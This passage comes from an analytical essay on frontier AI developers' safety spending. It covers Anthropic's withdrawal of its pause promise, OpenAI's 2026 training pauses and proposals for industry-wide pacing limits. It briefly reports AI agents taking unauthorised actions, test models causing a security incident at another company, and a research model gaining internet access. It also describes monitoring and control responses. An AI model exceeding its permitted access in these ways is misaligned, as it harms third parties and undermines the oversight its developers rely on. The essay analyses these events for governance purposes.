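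Checking the results of automated alignment research may be harder than producing them. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and he proposes using that work to help automate more conceptual research safely. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* warns that without good measures of success, AI could produce a lot of impressive research that achieves little. It adds that much theoretical work must be done one step at a time, so thousands of AIs working in parallel would not help much.

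The same essay describes automated alignment researchers as central to the safety plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That description fits OpenAI's Superalignment plan better than Google DeepMind's. Shah and colleagues treated automation as a way to speed up safety research rather than as its main aim, though they also expected that AI would eventually have to do most of that research.

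*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues for starting slow research even if people can't finish it. A half-developed theory gives later AI researchers a direction to follow, so people rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. One commenter replied that short timelines still make such research perhaps ten times less useful, because it takes time away from urgent work. Another pointed out that AI will pursue a theory only if whoever controls the computing power lets it. OpenAI's refusals to give its own alignment team computing power suggest that this is a serious obstacle, though a third commenter expected that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. The argument is strongest for the early stages of a project, such as defining the problem and working out how to recognise a solution, which take relatively little effort.

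### Whether quick methods will work on stronger systems

Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, sooner than Shah and colleagues assumed. He nevertheless co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that pursues neglected research, much of it theoretical. He told Reed (2026) that the companies' current methods might work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models that are below human level in important respects. He expects a marked change once models surpass the people supervising them.

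Irving gave an example from Sparrow, an earlier Google DeepMind model. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, and then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems, because the good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. The developers could correct Sparrow, but Irving thinks a serious enough failure in a superintelligent system might be irreversible.

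Shah partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that success in aligning current models is little evidence about superhuman ones, because the problems that first worried him haven't yet appeared. The two men disagree mainly about whether researchers can approach those problems gradually. If they can, quick methods will improve along with the models. If a sharp change comes at human level, a company may discover that it needs theory when it no longer has time to develop it.

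Irving also thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since AI can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. If he is right, theory started now has a better chance of being finished in time, but a company could also argue for leaving it to AI. A forecast of short timelines therefore doesn't by itself determine which projects a researcher should choose.

### A sensible choice or too little spending

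A firm can choose the right projects and still spend too little on safety. In the earlier example, safeguards B (quick) and C (slow) each cost 1, and the firm bears 3 of a total harm of 30.

| Yearly chance of a discontinuity | Value of B to everyone | Value of C to everyone | Value of C to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 13.9 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 14.6 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

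A team that can do only one of these projects should choose B at any of the three rates. But at 5% and 15%, C is also worth far more to everyone than it costs, so a firm that can afford both but funds only B is underinvesting. At 25%, C only breaks even, so dropping it does little harm.

Records of staff and computing power would show whether a firm that closes a slow safety project is moving its researchers to quicker safety work or cutting safety by moving them to product development. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved to tasks such as detecting misuse and investigating suspicious behaviour by models, which looks like a change of safety projects. That does not show whether the company's total safety spending has kept up with its growth, and the shares of published research are only indirect evidence of this.

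It would also help to know what the team would do with a fifth more staff. If its leaders would put everyone on urgent work, they have better uses for staff than the slow projects, although the urgent work may itself be underfunded. If they can name slow projects that would probably finish in time and be worth the cost, but that the company won't fund, the company is underinvesting in those projects. A change in forecasts would provide another test, because a company that dropped slow research for lack of time should resume it if AGI starts to look further away.

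Finally, a gap in one company's research matters less if others fill it. Google DeepMind's team says it has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, partly because some projects gain nothing from being done inside a frontier developer. Agent foundations is a plausible example, since mathematicians can work on it without access to the newest models. Studying how those models learn is harder to leave to outsiders, who may lack the access and computing power.

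## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a plan for when it would hold a model back. In the plan, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for what the next model could do. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that one firm's pause would achieve little while its rivals carried on. Accepting delay is a form of safety spending, so a firm that promises to pause is committing to spend on safety, though it bears no expense until it has to pause.

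### The old promise and its exceptions

The original policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic described levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards each level required. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, quotes the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

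The promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise therefore already depended on rivals, but Anthropic put this condition in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

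To comply with the old rules, Anthropic built filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons, and activated them with other ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In the post announcing the rewritten rules, Anthropic (2026) called the cost of this reasonable but doubted that it could on its own meet the requirements for more capable models. It cited a report in which RAND found that its highest security standard, meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers, was "currently not possible".

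### What Anthropic removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main change is to separate what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Pause, unless rivals lack equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
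| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
| Overall risk from all current models | No regular report | Report every three to six months |

For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises specific work instead of a level of safety. It will research unusually strong security, keep complete logs of its AI development and have AI search them for problems, and test its models systematically for misalignment.

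A public Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for such work. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. In the new Risk Reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions.

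The timing gives critics some grounds for suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, withdrawing a requirement that was about to take effect. Little analysis was lost, however, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, and the new Risk Reports cover the same subject.

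### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic commits itself to act in response to its competitors' position.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
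| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about the safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

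These commitments don't cover the situation that worries people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Nor do they cover cases where Anthropic can't tell how careful a competitor is, because it must delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. If every developer adopted the same appendix, they could all keep racing while each waited for proof that the others were safe, as in a stag hunt.

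Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold that proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival trying to judge Anthropic's safety from the published version would not have seen that evidence.

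The first two commitments also depend on what "highly capable" means. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, a model instead counts if Anthropic could replace all its research scientists and engineers with AI at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and algorithms would normally together give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the speed means an 81-fold improvement. Progress does not count as doubled if AI tools merely keep it steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

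Anthropic said in a filing for investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). That satisfies only the first half of the first situation. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to claim because Amodei wrote the same month that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic could therefore announce that it had reached the most serious threshold in its policy without having to delay anything.

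### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to pause in such situations, and the new wording doesn't commit it to doing so. Version 3.2, later that month, made a more practical change. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, mainly redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

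Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose to outsiders that it has made redactions. It also reduced staff access to the full Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

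### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when AI was advancing so fast and competitors were racing ahead.

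An example with invented numbers shows what the argument assumes. Three developers have an equal chance of being first to build very advanced AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one is first and 30% if either of the others is. The overall risk is p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the careful firm's chance of being first, a is the risk of catastrophe if it is first, and b is the risk if a rival is first.

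| What happens | p | a | b | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 33% | 10% | 30% | 23.3% |
| The careful firm drops out and its rivals carry on as before | 0% | – | 30% | 30.0% |
| The careful firm drops out and its rivals become more careful | 0% | – | 20% | 20.0% |
| The careful firm pauses briefly to improve its safeguards | 25% | 5% | 30% | 23.8% |

If the careful firm drops out and its rivals don't react, the risk rises, as Anthropic fears, by almost seven percentage points. A short pause raises it by less than half a point, and would lower it if the rivals' risk fell even slightly, from 30% to 29.4%. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against leaving the race but weak against pausing for a few weeks, so it matters how long the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop. If one company can't build the safeguards at all, pausing until they are ready amounts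 to leaving the race.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic is the more careful firm. In the simple race described earlier, where all firms are alike and the losers get nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 33% when one of three firms leaves. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, a firm that visibly holds back can also lead its rival to hold back, at least when the risk is high enough.

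Anthropic believes that rivals respond to its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reported that those companies then became more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Anthropic's February post also pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first framework.

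These claims are compatible with the case against a lone pause if rivals copy easy practices but not difficult ones. Publishing a framework takes little effort, while a firm that matched a six-month halt could lose its position. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if that costs no more than it cost the rival. But Anthropic's argument depends on whether rivals would match a long pause by a leading developer, which nobody has tested.

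### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI made its rules depend on rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

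This resembles the exception Anthropic added in 2024, although Anthropic's also applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, but that under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful a rival is, because OpenAI's requirements then stay in force while Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's exception depends on a public event, so outsiders can check whether it applies, but that also means it doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally. Either company can rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did, and the main consequence is a loss of trust.

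### An honest retreat or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They also noted that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

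Anthropic's later conduct gives their second point some support. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. It might have been slower to declare this if it had then been required to pause.

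The Risk Reports have also revealed failures. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters and downgraded Anthropic's February verdict. The filters are one of the few protections that Anthropic still promises to maintain regardless of what its rivals do. Few companies would volunteer this information, but the gap shows that an unconditional promise can fail without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

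Williams and Freund still objected that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, while a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies a release won't alarm governments in the same way. They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adopting the new reports. And they argued that if the problem is that no firm can stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its October roadmap, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, and Amodei's November essay outlines a law.

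A more basic criticism is that Anthropic's example isn't good enough to justify racing in order to set it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, argues that Anthropic encourages others both to build superintelligence faster and to copy safety standards he considers "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being in the lead, which weakens the case that Anthropic would lose all its influence if it paused.

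### A lost promise and a larger safety effort

Withdrawing the promise did not in itself cut any safety work. Anthropic kept its existing protections and took on duties that require staff and computing power. The assessment of misaligned AI alone takes up more than 60 pages of its August *Risk Report* (2026). By April the company had launched the security research projects on its roadmap. However, the policy sets no minimum budget or number of staff, although Williams and Freund had suggested such minimums as an easy way to make the goals more credible.

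Anthropic has also accepted delays that its policy didn't clearly require. After its AI agents took unauthorised actions, it paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). In November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he described this as a precaution and not a response to an incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also held back some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of a new model.

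Anthropic also moved staff to safety work. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, dozens of technical employees had moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following from the teams that build models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show what share of the fast-growing company now works on safety. But they point to an increase in safety staff nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise.

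Withdrawing a promise to pause can reduce the delay a firm should expect, even if the promise might never have led to a pause. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the old policy would have required a one-year halt, and a 50% chance that Anthropic would have complied. Withdrawing the promise then saved the company an expected 1.2 months of delay, slightly less than the six weeks it gave up in November. But the company chose the six-week delay when it could bear one, whereas the old promise would have applied when safeguards were missing and stopping would have hurt the company most.

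The delay also didn't hurt Anthropic's stock market value. Its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, though weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking may have contributed. One day's share price can't show whether Anthropic could afford a longer pause, but it doesn't support the fear that investors would punish even a short one.

Fear of rivals explains the withdrawal better than a short time horizon does. Anthropic does expect a discontinuity, since it says its automated research threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. But if it had only doubted that it had time for slow work, it would have dropped its ambitious security research and kept the right to stop for a few weeks of testing. It kept both, and withdrew only the promise that could have forced it to stop while others continued.

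The waiting period Amodei proposed in November shows how much rivals matter to Anthropic's plans. He wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until rivals have to do the same, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

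## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, although no rival had agreed to do the same. The pause is the strongest case against a simple version of the claim, because OpenAI expected AI to change rapidly and still accepted delay and cost for safety.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. As the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to strengthen its training systems and monitor more of what models do there. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. Much of the work on Astra, its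 next major model, also waited until engineers moved it to more secure systems. They moved safety and alignment work first, whereas two years earlier OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused its alignment team extra chips.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. According to 杨's Chinese financial news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, the company's executives did not estimate the eventual delay.

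Two developments led to the decision. In July, OpenAI models under test had caused a security incident at another company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the company had never before paused development over safety. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause under its old promise, but OpenAI did pause under a similar one. The promise may not have been decisive, though, because OpenAI was also dealing with a recent incident, and Altman told reporters that no single event had settled the matter. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting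 the framework, so the next version may not contain the same commitment.

### Why the monitoring doesn't cost 20% of all computing power

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model to produce output) being monitored. The monitoring covers only some inference. In August, OpenAI required it whenever its more capable models used software tools during reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Much of a developer's compute goes to other work, such as the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

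If monitored inference uses a share m of OpenAI's total computing power, the monitoring uses 0.2 × m of the total. OpenAI did not give a figure for m in its announcement. If m were 15%, the monitoring would use 3% of the total. It would use 20% only if OpenAI devoted all its computing power to running monitored models. The similarity between the 20% monitoring figure and the 20% that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023 is therefore a coincidence.

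According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so the expense reduces either the company's earnings or the computing power left for other work.

### Safety work that is ready in time

Altman had publicly set OpenAI a target of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A target isn't a forecast, and an automated researcher might not bring a discontinuity at once. But if OpenAI thought in August 2026 that there was an even chance of a discontinuity by that date, that is equivalent to about a 35% chance each year. A safeguard that takes a month to install would then have a 96% chance of being ready before the discontinuity, compared with 17% for a four-year research programme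 like the one OpenAI announced in 2023.

OpenAI also pays for monitoring as it goes, which makes the decision less sensitive to the horizon. Suppose monitoring costs c a year, prevents ordinary losses of b a year, and prevents a loss of L when the discontinuity comes. In continuous time, with a discount rate r and a hazard rate h, its value is

(b + h × L − c) / (r + h)

The horizon appears in the denominator, where it changes the size of the result but not its sign. The monitoring is worth having if the numerator is positive, and the numerator rises with the hazard rate, h. If c is 1, b is 0.6 and L is 3, the numerator is −0.25 at a hazard rate of 5% and 0.35 at 25%, so only the firm with the shorter horizon should buy the monitoring.

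A pause differs because the firm loses all the time at the start, but it can still recover that time quickly. If there is a 20% chance each month of an incident that would stop work for two weeks, the firm can expect to lose 0.4 weeks a month. A two-week pause that removed this risk would save as much time as it took within five months, well before March 2028, so it would benefit even a firm that cared nothing about harm to others.

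The monitoring brought a benefit within weeks. 杨 reported that OpenAI's researchers had taken about a week to discover the July incident. When another model overstepped its limits in September, an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. The comparison is rough because the later incident was less serious, but eight-year research could not have produced any such improvement by then.

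However, the arithmetic doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until August. It had expected rapid progress for years, yet before the July incident it monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest. Pachocki acknowledged that the company had suitable monitoring tools but had not used them on the tests in question, because it underestimated the model. OpenAI expected rapid change about as much in June as in August, so something else must have changed its spending, most obviously the incident and the test results on Astra.

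Long-term safety work is harder to assess. 杨 reported that OpenAI was moving many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. The alignment work OpenAI described in its announcement, such as teaching models to be honest about their actions and discouraging them from cheating on tasks, mostly concerns current training runs. It is unclear whether the researchers came from product teams or from slower safety projects. Total safety staffing rose only if they came from product teams.

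### A release, a second halt and a restart

OpenAI had already resumed some RL under tighter controls by the time it announced the pause. On 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, it began releasing Astra in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and said that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. The pause may have set back OpenAI's research, but it did not keep the company's next major product off the market for long.

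The September incident, in which an internal research model briefly gained limited access to the internet, led to a second halt, which OpenAI disclosed on the 25th. The company stopped training and testing its newest models, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued. It also decided to abandon the training run involved and begin a new one with more alignment work built in. Scrapping a run costs more than pausing it, because the computing power already used is lost. A few days later, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI had also withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1.

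OpenAI resumed RL on its frontier models on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters dated the incident to 2 September and 北京商报 to 20 September, so the second halt may have lasted between about one and four weeks. The Reuters story doesn't mention the large run that OpenAI put on hold in August. If that run was part of the October restart, it had been on hold for at least six weeks after the August announcement.

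Security problems remained after training resumed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had started its own search for such weaknesses, and it had said in September that it might pause again. It was accepting repeated short delays rather than one that would last until outsiders could find nothing wrong.

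### Liability, the share listing and Washington

A company might pause after a serious incident whatever it believed about the future of AI, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. Liability is one ordinary reason. KSL reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its AI agents. Any that suffered damage might seek compensation, which would turn part of an externality into a cost for OpenAI. The evidence that liability influenced the decision to pause is circumstantial, but a firm exposed to such claims has a clear interest in preventing another incident.

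OpenAI also had to consider its reputation with investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Nolan observed that the two seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival. This would explain why OpenAI made its pause public and kept it short.

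An upcoming share listing can also discourage caution. 杨 thought the pause might affect OpenAI's listing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, although another investor found them credible. A second incident just before a listing could hurt OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training, but releasing a product late could too.

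Government pressure was also growing. In the five weeks before mid-July, the US government had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, described lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging them to pause, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. A company may prefer a short pause on its own terms if it fears being forced into a long one.

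OpenAI also had reason to pause in order to keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. Losing experienced researchers might delay the next model more than a two-week pause would.

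Together these pressures could account for the pause even at a firm that expected no discontinuity. They all make an accident in the next few months more damaging to OpenAI, and even a firm with a short horizon would give full weight to harm that soon. The case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that expecting a discontinuity makes a firm cut safety spending across the board, but much weaker evidence that the expectation made OpenAI spend more.

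### Anthropic's different answer

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. In a close race, slowing down puts a firm at a greater disadvantage when a rival has declared that it won't. OpenAI's two-week pause had begun before Anthropic's statement, but the company kept its largest run on hold afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with any model in which a firm always matches its rival's speed.

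Anthropic acted more like OpenAI than its statement suggested. When it said no pause was necessary, it had probably already begun its own pause of several weeks, which it disclosed about two weeks after the statement. The statement and the pause may be compatible, since a developer can hold back its riskiest training without stopping work on its best models. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before either company's incidents became public.

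Nolan reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a result of employees' calls for a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar incidents within weeks of each other, and both blamed parts of their RL. This shared problem explains their similar responses at least as well as the possibility that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. Neither company's pause gave the other much assurance, because a competitor could read that OpenAI had stopped some training but could not confirm it or know when the next pause would come.

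### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the leading developers had asked for such assurance on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Pachocki signed the letter.

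They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down in case AI became more capable faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not ask for a pause. Their central argument, as summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of coordinating don't yet exist. People taking part in the race were describing the same collective problem that race models describe.

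Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and The Decoder pointed out that the signatories disagreed with one another. Someone who wants a halt this year can sign the same letter as someone who wants a way to pause that is never used. The letter is good evidence that many employees and several executives expected rapid change and worried about it, but much weaker evidence of how much delay they would accept.

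The companies had been asking for shared rules before the July incident became public, so embarrassment can't be the whole reason. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all published proposals for regulation by mid-July. In an earlier post, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself.

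Pachocki went further in September, days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Shared limits and how to measure them

By late November OpenAI had a more specific idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki had proposed common limits with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually appeared, then

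perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

A model that always gives 20 words an equal chance of coming next has a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers could agree on a perplexity that no model may go below until its maker has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a developer would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits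 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

A limit tied to safeguards differs from the fixed waiting period that Amodei proposed in the same month. If a safeguard took a year to build, a 90-day wait would end too early, but this limit would hold until the work was done. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that takes. But a waiting period is easier for a government to check, because a limit based on ability requires a measure that everyone trusts.

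Perplexity may not be that measure, because RL can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model with RL. That would be unfortunate, since both companies paused RL training in the summer and partly blamed it for their models' behaviour.

Each company may also prefer a measure that suits its own models. A limit on how capable models can be restrains the leading company and gives the others time to catch up. OpenAI stands to lose from its own proposal if its unreleased models are the best, and to gain if a rival's are. Outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models, so they can't tell how much OpenAI was offering to give up.

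### How much restraint firms accept alone

The events of 2026 partly support the view that firms want restraint but will not exercise it alone. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training for weeks without any agreement, and OpenAI kept its largest run on hold even after its closest rival said it saw no need to pause. But they acted alone only when the pause was short, a recent failure had made the risk obvious, and customers could keep using existing products. For longer pauses, they asked for rules that would bind everyone.

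In the stag hunt described earlier, a firm behaves this way if it would honour a shared limit but doesn't trust its rivals to. But a firm that wanted credit for supporting limits it never expected to face would make the same public statements. The delays and the scrapped training run suggest that OpenAI's concern was sincere, although they also protected OpenAI itself. OpenAI would show more clearly that it was willing to sacrifice an advantage for others if it adopted one of its proposed limits before its rivals did and let outsiders verify that it complied.

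## What prospectuses, publications and job adverts show about safety spending

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so this one deserves more weight than a chief executive's essay.

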